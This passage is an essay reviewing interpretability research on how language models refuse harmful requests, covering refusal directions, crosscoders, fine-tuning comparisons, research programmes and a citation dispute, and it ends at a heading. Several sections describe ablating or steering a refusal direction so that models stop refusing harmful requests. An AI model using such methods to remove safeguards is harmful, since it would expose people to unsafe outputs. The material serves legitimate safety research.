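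In their April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits, and assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. If both claims were right, fine-tuning would have to build refusal from circuits that pretraining had formed for other purposes. Within five months, researchers had evidence that models can learn to refuse before fine-tuning.

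### Refusal before fine-tuning

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

The team then computed a refusal direction from each version and applied both to the base model. In Qwen and Gemma, adding either direction raised refusals of harmful requests above 88%, and ablation stopped nearly all refusals. A direction from the chat model would be unlikely to work this way unless the base model's later layers already responded to it. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism in these two models.

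LLaMA 1 was different. Its base version refused about half of the harmful requests, often in a few blunt words, and ablation did not stop these refusals. Adding the base model's direction often produced what the team calls "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims it doesn't understand or can't help. Ablating the base model's direction in Vicuna didn't stop refusals either, although ablating Vicuna's own direction did. Fine-tuning seems to have changed more in this model than in the others.

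One possible reason is that LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, while newer base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals in later web text. Readers of the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen2, the next Qwen generation, included synthetic text and instruction examples, so these "base" models have seen more than ordinary web text. But ChatGPT's output can't explain every case, since LLaMA 1 refused without it. Pythia 12B, an older open model, also refused 13% of harmful requests. One reader suggested, more simply, that base models predict refusals because assistants in ordinary writing often turn down harmful instructions.

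Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether a base model's refusal direction works in a chat model. They took directions from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's finished chat model, and Tulu 3 SFT, which other researchers had fine-tuned on example answers only. The table shows how often the finished chat model refused when they applied each direction.

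| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction ablated | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Finished chat model | 1% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction. But a direction for truthfulness stayed almost the same, and a classifier trained on the base model's activations worked about as well on those of the fine-tuned models.

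The base model's direction may have been a poor one. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and ablating its own direction lowered this to 17%. A difference in means from a model that rarely refuses may mostly reflect the topics of the requests. However, adding the same direction to Tulu 3 SFT made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests. The Tulu direction also worked fairly well in Meta's model, although the two models were fine-tuned separately. Their shared base model may have influenced which direction fine-tuning produced, but similar training examples could have done the same.

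### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. It reads both models' activations on the same text and gives each latent a single strength f, but two vectors, b for the base model and c for the chat model:

- base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + constant
- chat activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + constant

If a latent's two vectors are about equally long, both models use it. If b is close to zero and c is not, fine-tuning appears to have added the latent.

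Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of a crosscoder's "chat-only" latents represent concepts the base model also has. Each latent has one vector for each model, and standard training penalises the length of both. If a concept adds 5 to the chat model's activations and 1 to the base model's, the crosscoder may reduce its total loss by setting the base model's vector to zero and leaving that smaller contribution unexplained. It may also split one shared concept into two latents, one for each model, at no extra penalty.

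One study compared the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions and checked how well each chat-only latent explained the base model's activations. Most of the standard crosscoder's chat-only latents were not specific to the chat model. A second crosscoder, which keeps only the most active latents instead of penalising length, largely avoided this problem. Several of its chat-only latents were for refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another is active when a user expresses dislike of French people but not when a user asks how to build a bomb.

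To test whether such latents matter, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a reply, adding the half of the latents most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%. These figures are averages over general conversations, so they don't measure the effect on refusal.

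These latents appear to be evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only adjusts what already exists, though Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has become active in different situations. The hypothesis survives in a weaker form, in which pretraining supplies part of the mechanism and fine-tuning changes it more in some models than in others.

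### Three methods on three models

Finished chat models differ in their training data and in many undocumented steps, so comparing them reveals little about any one method. For *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a September 2026 study, researchers at Macquarie University did the fine-tuning themselves. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B by three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers.
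- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) also works by imitation, but the examples include written reasoning about whether the request is safe, placed before the answer.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) uses pairs of answers. The model learns to imitate the preferred answer and to make it more likely relative to the rejected one.

If P is the model's probability for an answer, adjusted for length, its odds are P / (1 − P). ORPO minimises:

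imitation loss − 0.1 × log σ(log odds of preferred − log odds of rejected)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The second part of the loss is large when the model favours the rejected answer and shrinks towards zero as the model comes to favour the preferred answer.

The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of 420 harmful prompts, many of them disguised, that the model answered unsafely. The second is the percentage of 250 harmless but alarming prompts that the model refused.

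| Model | Before training | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one from Ra-SFT. The team concludes that training on reasoning creates a distinct pathway. However, part of the similarity between SFT and ORPO may arise because ORPO's loss includes SFT's imitation objective.

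### MLP layers in Qwen, a shift in Llama

The researchers looked for the components involved in refusal by patching activations from runs on harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones. They patched whole layers first, then the MLPs and attention heads in the five layers with the largest effects. Components with positive scores support refusal, and those with negative scores suppress it.

| Model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
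|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma 2 9B | All similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | All similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3 8B | MLP in layer 32 | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

Qwen relied mainly on MLP layers under every method, which suggests that its architecture or pretraining determined the pattern. In Llama, the training seems to have mattered, because the leading component changed from an attention head under SFT to MLP layers under the other two methods. That attention head works against refusal.

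The team describes refusal in Gemma under SFT and ORPO as redundant because every component it tested had a similar score. But if the components were redundant, overwriting one of them during a run on a harmful prompt should change little, so the scores would be close to zero.

### Three criteria for safety training

The paper proposes that safety training should meet three criteria:

- Refusal does not depend too heavily on one type of component.
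- Steering the model towards safety preserves its other abilities.
- Small, local edits can correct its safety behaviour.

The researchers report that no method met all three criteria. Llama's abilities suffered most. When the researchers added its refusal direction at a strength of 10, its accuracy on 200 MMLU exam questions fell from 28.5–35.5% to 0–4% with every method. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed under steering. In its Ra-SFT version, steering at layers 22 to 26 cut unsafe replies on a separate set of harmful prompts from 36.0% to 17.2%.

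For the third criterion, the researchers steered single attention heads. This did not help in Gemma. In Llama, it disrupted the output even at a strength of zero, which should have changed nothing, so a bug in the code may be the cause. They tried such edits in only three of the nine fine-tuned models and never edited a single MLP layer, although an MLP was the top-ranked component in eight of the nine.

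No method did well in every respect, but the experiments don't show that a better one is impossible. They therefore don't establish what the team calls a trilemma, in which a gain on one criterion means a loss on another. One of the team's objections to Ra-SFT is the computation needed to write out the reasoning, which isn't among the criteria. The team also faults ORPO for over-refusal, but steering the ORPO-trained version of Gemma away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while unsafe replies rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% and exam accuracy held steady.

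### Other explanations for the differences

The training data differed between methods, although the paper says that only the training method varied. SFT and Ra-SFT used 20,000 prompts: 16,000 everyday requests from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so the team built a separate set of 11,179 prompts from BeaverTails, apparently without any everyday requests. ORPO's low rate of unsafe replies could therefore come from a much higher proportion of safety examples. With the same batch size and number of passes through the data, ORPO also updated the model only about 260 times, compared with about 470 times for each of the other two methods.

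A difference in how two datasets word their refusals could look like a difference between training methods. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied how a small OLMo 2 model learns the first word of a refusal. Each training example pushes the final activation towards the vector for that word, so if every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", they all push in the same direction. In further training experiments, refusals depended less on any single direction when their openings were more varied.

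Qwen's starting point is also unclear. The paper says that all training began from base models, but it also calls Qwen3 8B a reasoning model, with a thinking mode that the team switched on for Ra-SFT and off for the other methods. Before the team's training, Qwen already refused 17.2% of the alarming but harmless prompts, far more than Llama or Gemma. If it had already had some chat training, its reliance on MLP layers might come from that stage. The study also tests only one pretrained model per architecture, so it can't separate the effects of architecture from those of pretraining.

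All three models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the balance between components may change with size. Frank, for instance, found that single heads had weaker effects in larger models.

Refusal is also hard to measure consistently across these models. The Ra-SFT versions of Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning first, and the researchers removed it before deciding whether an answer was a refusal. Llama's Ra-SFT version often skips the reasoning. The comparison therefore includes both models that decide immediately whether to refuse and models that may decide while writing. In a repeat run of Gemma's ORPO version with the same settings, the model answered 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) that it had refused the first time.

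Patching scores are hard to compare across models because each is a fraction of that model's gap in refusal score between harmful and harmless runs. If a patch lowers the refusal score by 2 points, the patching score is 0.2 in a model with a gap of 10 but 0.5 in one with a gap of 4. A model that over-refuses may have a small gap, which would inflate the patching score of every component. This could explain the uniformly high scores in Gemma's SFT and ORPO versions, which over-refused far more than its Ra-SFT version.

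The comparison between component types is also uneven, because an MLP score covers a whole layer, while a head score covers one of 32 heads in Llama and Qwen, or one of 16 in Gemma. Many small contributions from heads could add up to more than one large MLP score. When Siu and colleagues scored whole attention layers, these scored higher than MLP layers even in a smaller Qwen3 model. However, they examined earlier layers, and the five layers the Macquarie team chose left out most of these.

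The team checked its rankings by resampling the prompts, but this doesn't show how much the rankings would change if the model were retrained with a different random seed. One result does fit the hypothesis of Arditi and colleagues. The Llama head in layer 30 suppressed refusal under all three methods, with scores of −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15, which could happen if pretraining created the head's role and each method adjusted it. Patching the same head in the base model would show whether it had this role before fine-tuning, but the paper gives no component scores for base models.

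## How independent researchers, universities and companies share the work

Training nine models, as the Macquarie team did, takes more computing power than most individuals can pay for. Examining a finished model takes much less, which is one reason people without a university or company post have been able to lead research on refusal. But they rarely work alone. The single-direction project, for example, had help from two mentoring programmes, two funders, a professor who provided computing resources, and advisers at AI companies.

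### From a mentoring programme to a conference paper

Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso started working on refusal in 2023 under Nina Panickssery in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), where newcomers to AI safety spend a few months on a project with a more experienced mentor. Their project led to *Refusal mechanisms*, the December 2023 post about six attention heads in Llama 2 7B.

Arditi and Aaquib Syed continued the project in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS (then short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a research fellowship. They joined the group, or "stream", led by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Wes Gurnee helped supervise. The team posted its main finding in April 2024, released the full paper in June, and published it at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

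Arditi and colleagues included a statement in the paper of what each author did.

| Author | Affiliation | Part in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Arditi | Independent | Led the research and writing; discovered that ablating one direction stops refusals |
| Oscar Obeso | ETH Zürich | Ran early steering experiments; built and ran the paper's experiments with Arditi |
| Aaquib Syed | University of Maryland | Ran early tests of how changes along a direction affect behaviour |
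| Daniel Paleka | ETH Zürich | Helped check that altered models stayed coherent; suggested more thorough evaluations; helped with the writing |
| Nina Panickssery | Anthropic | First proposed extracting a linear refusal direction; advised the 2023 project |
| Wes Gurnee | MIT | Advised on methods and experiments; helped with the writing and framing |
| Neel Nanda | None listed | Supervised the project |

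The idea, the discovery and the main supervision came from three different people. The two lead authors did most of the experimental work, and Paleka's role was closest to that of an internal critic.

The April post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, had a shorter contribution statement. Panickssery and Paleka were not yet authors. The team thanked them for conversations and review, and mentioned Panickssery's guidance only in connection with the SPAR project. Two months later both were authors, and the team credited Panickssery with proposing the search for a direction. Contribution statements are more informative than a list of names, but they are the authors' own accounts and can change.

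Readers of the April post also took part in a small way. The post made the finding public before the team had finished checking it, so outsiders could comment while there was still time to change the experiments. When one reader asked about side effects, Arditi replied that the team already planned to measure how well the altered models predicted web and chat text, and to run standard tests such as MMLU. The June paper included these measurements.

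### Money, computers and desks

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks from AI and other large-scale threats, funded Arditi and Obeso. AI Safety Support, a charity, funded Arditi and Syed. Florian Tramèr, a professor at ETH Zürich, provided computing resources and commented on a draft. The team also thanked the staff of two shared workspaces, Lighthaven in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI.

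The computing resources mattered because the largest model in the study has 72 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 144 gigabytes. A standard research graphics processor held 80 gigabytes at the time, so the model would not fit on one without compression. Gemma 2B needs only about 5 gigabytes and runs on a good home computer. A researcher with no institutional support could have found the direction in the smallest models, but would have struggled to show that it exists in the largest.

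Arditi was independent in that he had no employer, but he relied on grants, a university's computers, and supervisors with jobs or posts elsewhere. The paper does not show how much each of these contributed, or whether the project would have failed without it.

### A two-week project

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* began on a much smaller scale. Daniel Lee and Eric Breck did the first version in a two-week sprint during the training phase of MATS 7.0, under Nanda and Arthur Conmy. Arditi, who had taken part in MATS a year earlier, was their teaching assistant. After the sprint, Lee and Arditi extended the experiments, wrote up the results and released a notebook of the analyses.

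Lee and Breck were able to get started in two weeks because other people had already done the slow work. The 2024 paper supplied the method for finding a refusal direction. Google had released the weights of Gemma 2 2B, and Google DeepMind had trained and published sparse autoencoders for it. A public website provided labels for the latents. Lee and Breck only had to connect these parts with a gradient calculation.

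The short schedule probably also explains why the study covers only three prompts and one layer. That scope is reasonable for a two-week project if readers treat the result as a lead to follow up. Work can continue after a sprint only if someone has the time and money, and here one of the participants and the teaching assistant later extended the study.

Other people had the same question. One reader commented that this was exactly the project they had hoped to do at MATS. As part of an application to the same stream, Tan had already studied how a Gemma model computes refusal, in *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*. When newcomers read the same papers and use the same free tools, they are likely to take the same next step. Duplicate work wastes effort if nobody compares the results, but two independent attempts at one question can also serve as a check on each other.

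### How the programmes choose people

SPAR began as a student programme. Sett's early announcement, *SPAR seeks advisors and students for AI safety projects*, describes it as the work of groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford, with 18 projects in its first wave. The organisation Kairos has since taken it over. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from companies, universities and government institutes. It listed 18 of the projects under mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

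In SPAR, mentors propose the projects, set the questions for applicants and decide whom to take, and they can turn everyone down. Mentees need no earlier research experience. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. SPAR uses these figures to encourage people to apply widely, which is sound advice, although people who send more applications may also be better prepared.

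MATS puts applicants through more stages. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, every applicant writes short answers and takes a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance in the empirical track, which covers most work of the kind described here, then take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research judgement. The coding test takes three to five hours. Applicants who pass this stage rank the streams they want to join, mentors interview and rank them, and a matching process combines both sets of rankings.

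According to an online analysis of MATS and its summer 2026 selection, each stream reviewed its own applications until the central tests were introduced in 2026. About 2,200 people entered the summer round, for a cohort of around 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so roughly one in 18 could expect a place.

Some streams also ask for a piece of research. The experiments in *Do we need sparsity afterall*, on the MLP neurons of Gemma 2 2B, were done for an application to Nanda's summer 2026 stream and took about 20 hours over eight days. A sample of research is probably a better guide to research ability than a degree or a reasoning test. But it takes each applicant half a working week, and a student on holiday can find that time more easily than someone with a job and children.

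The third programme, the Anthropic Fellows Program, is run by a company and started in early 2025. Anthropic's researchers present project ideas, and fellows choose among them and shape the project with a mentor. Applicants do not need a doctorate, published papers or earlier work in machine learning. The subject has to fit the company's research priorities, so fellows have less freedom to choose a question than grant-funded researchers, though not obviously less than SPAR mentees who join a mentor's project.

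### What the programmes pay for

The three programmes suit people in different circumstances, because they differ so much in what they pay.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Research costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time and remote | None as of April 2025 | Project grants of up to $30,000 |
| MATS | 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month for technical work |
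| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week for cohorts starting in mid-2026 | About $15,000 a month |

SPAR told mentees in 2025 that it was exploring ways to pay them but that they should not count on it. According to SPAR, mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week, so they can keep a job or continue a degree, and mentors give 2 to 10 hours. The programme handles the administration and requires regular written reports, which is meant to keep part-time projects moving.

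MATS now offers fellows more money than it did for summer 2026, when it offered a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for the whole programme. Its website now lists a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing budget. The computing figure seems to describe non-technical tracks, since MATS allows those fellows up to $8,000 a month and technical fellows up to $16,000. After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and MATS reports that more than 80% of those who apply succeed.

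Anthropic's weekly stipend comes to about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times what MATS pays, though MATS also covers housing and meals. Their computing budgets for technical projects are similar, and either would pay for many experiments on models with a few billion parameters, the size most refusal studies use.

### Self-reported results

All three programmes publish self-reported figures on what became of their participants. MATS states that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its announcement for summer 2026 gave about 80%, when it counted 446 fellows; it now counts 631 alumni. The difference could reflect newer graduates who are still looking for work, older ones who have left the field, or a change in what counts as working in it. Publication and citation totals have also risen, but existing papers can gain citations even if nobody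 publishes new ones.

The analysis of the summer 2026 selection includes a survey of alumni careers, with a strong caveat. Participation was voluntary, and engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The alumni also judged for themselves how much MATS had contributed to their careers.

Anthropic reports that over 65% of more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time. Anthropic said in an earlier job advertisement that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The 65% and 80% figures may not conflict, because producing a paper differs from publishing work, and recent fellows have had less time to do either. SPAR states that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints co-authored by mentees.

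These numbers don't measure what a programme adds, even if they are all exact. A programme that admits one applicant in 18, after coding tests and interviews, selects people who might well have found research jobs anyway. To estimate the programme's effect, someone would have to follow both the applicants who narrowly got a place and those who narrowly missed one. That comparison needs the two groups to be similar, and SPAR tells rejected applicants that the difference between them and the people accepted can be small.

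### University teams

University groups usually work without these short cohorts. Prakash and colleagues, who found the dormant latents, are a team of six: two at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, two at Nanyang Technological University, one at a public research institute in Singapore, and one at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. They published the study in March 2026 in a special track on AI alignment at AAAI, a general AI conference.

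Yeo and Prakash also worked together on the earlier study of separate latents for harm and refusal, with Yeo as first author, and both studies used the same two models. The pair could therefore take a question left open by the first project, such as how latents interact, and pursue it in models they already knew. This continuity is hard to get from a 12-week fellowship. However, errors in a shared set-up can also carry over, for instance if the public sparse autoencoders lack a latent that matters.

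An affiliation list gives less information than a contribution statement because it shows where the authors worked, but not who had the idea, ran the experiments or paid for the computers. It is therefore much harder to work out who did what in the Singapore studies than in the single-direction project, and the senior authors may have done more than supervise.

University and independent research also overlap. The single-direction paper has seven authors, five of whom listed a university or company affiliation, and a university provided its computing resources. Syed did his part of the work in a fellowship while affiliated with the University of Maryland.

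### Company teams and closed models

The clearest advantage of a company team is access to the model's internals. Someone who uses Claude through Anthropic's public interface can read its replies but cannot read or overwrite its activations, which makes nearly every experiment in the preceding sections impossible for them. Lindsey and 26 colleagues, who traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, all list Anthropic as their affiliation. The second person listed is Gurnee, a core contributor, whom the single-direction paper had listed at MIT less than a year earlier.

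Results that depend on a company's private access to its own model are hard for outsiders to check. An outside researcher who doubts that the word "bomb" alone caused a particular refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku can only ask Anthropic or look for the same pattern in another model. Anthropic's fellows have made the second option easier by releasing open-source tools for producing attribution graphs. Anyone can now trace circuits in the models the tools support, change the strength of a feature and see whether the output changes accordingly. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but not the specific findings about Claude.

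The Fellows Program doesn't generally give fellows the same access as the company's own researchers. According to the mid-2026 advertisement, fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, which outsiders can also use. For example, Shone and Dunlap's research on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came from this programme, and other people can repeat it. Fellows do gain mentors and money, and perhaps a sense of which questions the company's researchers consider promising.

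Some companies choose to work on open models. Nous Research did so in its search for refusal neurons, which built on work by another organisation, Transluce. Nous Research reports that for some behaviours, as few as eight pairs of contrasting prompts were enough to find a group of neurons. If that holds up, almost anyone could use the method. The ability to check a result therefore depends much more on whether the model is open than on whether the researchers work at a company.

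### Shared models and tools

Outsiders could do very little of this research if companies did not release model weights, and what companies choose to release also shapes the research. At least eight of the studies described so far use Gemma 2 2B, which is small, free to download and comes with ready-made sparse autoencoders. Using the same model made it possible to notice that two teams had singled out the same two heads, but it also means that many conclusions about refusal rest on one 26-layer model.

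Nanda's software library, TransformerLens, names every activation in a supported model, so researchers can store or overwrite it with a few lines of code. That code attaches to the model at points called hooks. Somebody has to adapt the library to each new model family, which takes time. Arditi joked in April 2024 that his team's finding was a good incentive to add Llama 3. The team had used TransformerLens to explore, and used it for the public demonstration because the code is simple to read. They ran the main experiments with hooks in PyTorch, the general-purpose library that TransformerLens is built on.

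Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a model is expensive, so researchers can instead use Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia displays the latents with automatic labels and example passages. Latent 11643 in one of the layer 22 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B illustrates both the convenience and the risk. Neuronpedia shows three labels for it, each written by a different language model, and all three labels mention refusing or rejecting.

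A researcher looking for refusal could find this latent in a few seconds. However, the examples come from 36,864 passages of general text, each 128 tokens long, so the latent may be active only when a text describes a refusal, such as a committee rejecting a proposal. Researchers would have to intervene on the latent to find out whether it helps the chat model decline a request.

The largest open models are hard to study on a small budget because their weights don't fit on an ordinary machine. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University in the United States, runs large open models on its own computers. Researchers use a library called NNsight to describe an experiment, such as replacing one attention head's output at layer 40 and returning the final scores, and the service runs it and sends back the result. Many people can share one copy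 of a model this way. Researchers can use the service only for models it hosts, which excludes closed models. The owners of those models would have to offer a similar service.

### Repeating the 2023 experiments

Public code and open weights also let outsiders check a team's results. Israel Adewuyi repeated the December 2023 experiments in *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*, using two newer models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, in place of Llama 2 7B. Adewuyi wanted to learn the tools of the field, and the original study looked approachable.

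Adewuyi kept the original first-word measure, despite suspecting that it loses a lot of information, but changed the prompts. Some objects in the original prompts take several tokens, which made the first results hard to interpret, so Adewuyi switched to objects that take only one.

The signal appeared in similar places. Patching the residual stream had the expected effects at the object and at the last token. It also had an effect in layers 8 to 15 at the full stop right after the object, much like the one at the bracket in Llama 2. Patching the attention outputs recovered much, but not all, of the refusal score at the full stop. The score reached 0.769 by layer 15 and was 0.771 at the last layer, so attention in the later layers added almost nothing there.

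Adewuyi selected 11 attention heads with a threshold of 0.005, described as arbitrary, and tried to make the models refuse harmless requests by adding the heads' contributions. This failed in the 2B Gemma model. In the 9B model it worked only when Adewuyi multiplied the contributions by more than 26, whereas the six heads in Llama 2 had needed a multiplier of at most 2. Adding the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests caused refusals in both Gemma models.

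Neither the heads nor the difference vector could stop refusals. Arditi and Obeso had suppressed refusal in Llama 2 by subtracting the heads' average difference, so this part did not reproduce. Adewuyi's summary describes the test as inhibiting refusal on "harmless prompts", but presumably means harmful ones, since harmless prompts would produce little refusal to inhibit.

These failures are not strong evidence against the original results, because the model family, the prompts and the selected heads all changed together. The low threshold may partly explain them. If the scores use the usual scale, a head that barely passes closes only half a percent of the gap between harmless and harmful runs. Eleven such heads would need a great deal of amplification to matter, and at 26 times their normal strength they probably push the model into states it never normally enters. So the claim that a handful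 of heads is sufficient for refusal may be true only of Llama 2, or it may also hold for Gemma, but with heads that this search missed. The later finding about ablating a direction is largely unaffected, because Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every token and layer, which is a much broader intervention.

Another small reproduction, *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, tests that later finding and defines success more carefully. Its author set the criteria in code before running any model. Ablating the direction had to lower the refusal rate for harmful requests by at least 0.5, and by at least 0.25 more than ablating a random direction did. Adding the direction had to raise the refusal rate for harmless requests by the same margins. The first model, Gemma 3 1B, failed at the baseline stage, before the author could judge the direction. Any such rule has this limit, because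 a model that refuses fewer than half of the harmful requests to begin with can't show a drop of 0.5.

Few published refusal studies set their criteria in advance. Doing so requires no extra resources, so a person working alone on a small model can adopt the practice as easily as a company can.

### Speed, access, continuity and mentors

These case records can show where each arrangement makes research easier or harder, but not which one produces better science. They cover projects that ended in a paper or a post that people noticed, while projects that failed left little trace. The teams also asked different questions, and the programmes chose people who were already promising.

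Independent researchers in mentoring programmes have worked quickly. The post on a single direction came less than five months after the post on six heads, and Lee and Breck had initial results in two weeks. Part of this speed comes from publishing on forums before a paper is ready, so some of the checking happens after publication. For example, the April 2024 post had no ability tests, which came two months later.

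Whether research continues has depended more on people than on programmes. The refusal work outlasted its SPAR project because Arditi and Obeso kept working on it, and because MATS and a grant-maker then supported it. If either application had failed, the work might have stopped at the six heads. SPAR says that many teams continue after their three months, and the MATS extension exists to let participants do the same, but both leave participants to reapply for money every few months. A doctoral student or a company employee can usually plan further ahead.

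The reliance on a few mentors is harder to judge. Nanda supervised the single-direction paper and co-led the stream behind the two-week sprint. He also co-wrote two of the main guides to activation patching and created the library many newcomers use to learn it. This concentration helps good advice spread quickly and makes studies easier to compare because they share methods, but it would spread a mentor's blind spots just as quickly. If a mentor thinks a line of research is unpromising, applicants have good reason to propose something else, so the mentor's view may never be tested.

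The application figures suggest that competition for places is considerable. SPAR says that well-known mentors and prestigious organisations attract the most applicants, and it advises people to consider less popular projects. It also accepts MATS scholars as mentors, provided that the projects they offer stay close to their own research. This creates more places for newcomers, many of them under mentors who were newcomers themselves a year or two earlier. Arditi similarly became a teaching assistant in the stream where he had trained.

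## Credit, peer review and the decision to publish

Publishing on a forum before a paper is ready brings early comments, including from people whose results the new work builds on. In April 2024 Arditi and his co-authors posted *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and called it a preview of a coming paper. The post included instructions for citing it but had no section on earlier research. Two researchers who had worked on *Representation Engineering* soon objected that they had already published the result.

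### The dispute in April 2024

Dan Hendrycks, one of those two authors, posted a comment from the other, Andy Zou. Zou wrote that section 6.2 of *Representation Engineering* "shows exactly this". His team had added a harmfulness direction to Vicuna 13B there, which made the model refuse more often. He also pointed to a demonstration notebook in the paper's code repository, where the team used a harmlessness direction to stop a model from refusing.

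The researchers who wrote the post replied that they had read section 6.2 carefully before writing and concluded that their findings were different. They argued that the direction in that section represented harm, not refusal, and that Zou's team had used it to strengthen refusal in one model. They agreed that causing refusals this way was not new, but said their main result was an intervention that consistently stopped refusals and left the model coherent. They hadn't known about the notebook, which covered one prompt on one model. When they had informally tried subtracting a refusal direction at particular layers, it had not worked reliably.

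Zou answered that stopping refusals only required a minus sign in front of the vector, and that either experiment showed a single direction can mediate refusal. He argued that projecting a direction out is one case of the linear operations his team had already used. Hendrycks added that they had tried projection and not found it worth the complication.

In this second reply, Zou also called the omission highly unusual, given how similar the work was. He wrote that people generally regard knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though he granted that norms are weaker for a blog post. Hendrycks, who had lightly edited this passage, added that the project's senior researchers had known about the paper for months.

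The authors apologised for leaving out related work and said they had always planned to cite *Representation Engineering* in the full paper. They still rejected the claim of duplication. They said the first comment had originally made only that claim, and that the sentence "This should be cited" appeared after they had replied. That would explain why their first answer defended the work's originality and did not address the missing citation.

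Nina Panickssery then listed what she considered new. She thought her own earlier forum post was the first work to change refusal in a chat model by adding vectors to the residual stream, but her method had damaged the text too much to be useful. In her view, the new post went beyond both her work and Zou's in several ways:

- It removed refusal with much less damage to the model's coherence and other abilities.
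- It studied projection thoroughly, and found that applying it at every layer worked better than steering at one.
- It compared harmful with harmless instructions, and examined which token position gave the best vector.
- It covered many models, and turned the intervention into a change to the weights.

The *Representation Engineering* side disputed nearly every item, replying that their models had also stayed coherent, that they too had used harmful and harmless instructions, projection and several layers, and that they had edited weights and tested many models. Panickssery accepted that much of this appeared somewhere in the paper, but asked whether they had done it to remove refusal in particular. She could not find the kind of weight edit the post described, since theirs involved further training.

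Panickssery wrote that she was not in the research group, but she had mentored the earlier project and later became an author of the paper. Her list is therefore better judged on its content than treated as a neutral verdict. Another commenter, who knew all the authors but had not worked on the project, thought both sides were assuming bad faith. The commenter thought the post had handled credit poorly at first, but that repeating an idea in a new set-up and on larger models was still valuable original work.

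On 28 April the authors added a related-work section, with a dated note saying the discussion had prompted it. They also removed the instructions for citing the post, to make clear that it was an informal write-up. In the new section they acknowledge a significant overlap between section 6.2 and their own results on causing refusals, and state that section 6.2 does not report results on stopping them. They also credit concept scrubbing, an earlier method that erases a concept at every layer. Its inventors had applied it to parts of speech and gender bias. Neel Nanda, the project's supervisor, agreed on X that *Representation Engineering* was highly relevant and said he would cite it. Hendrycks wrote that fair coverage in the paper would settle the matter.

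### How much the two studies overlap

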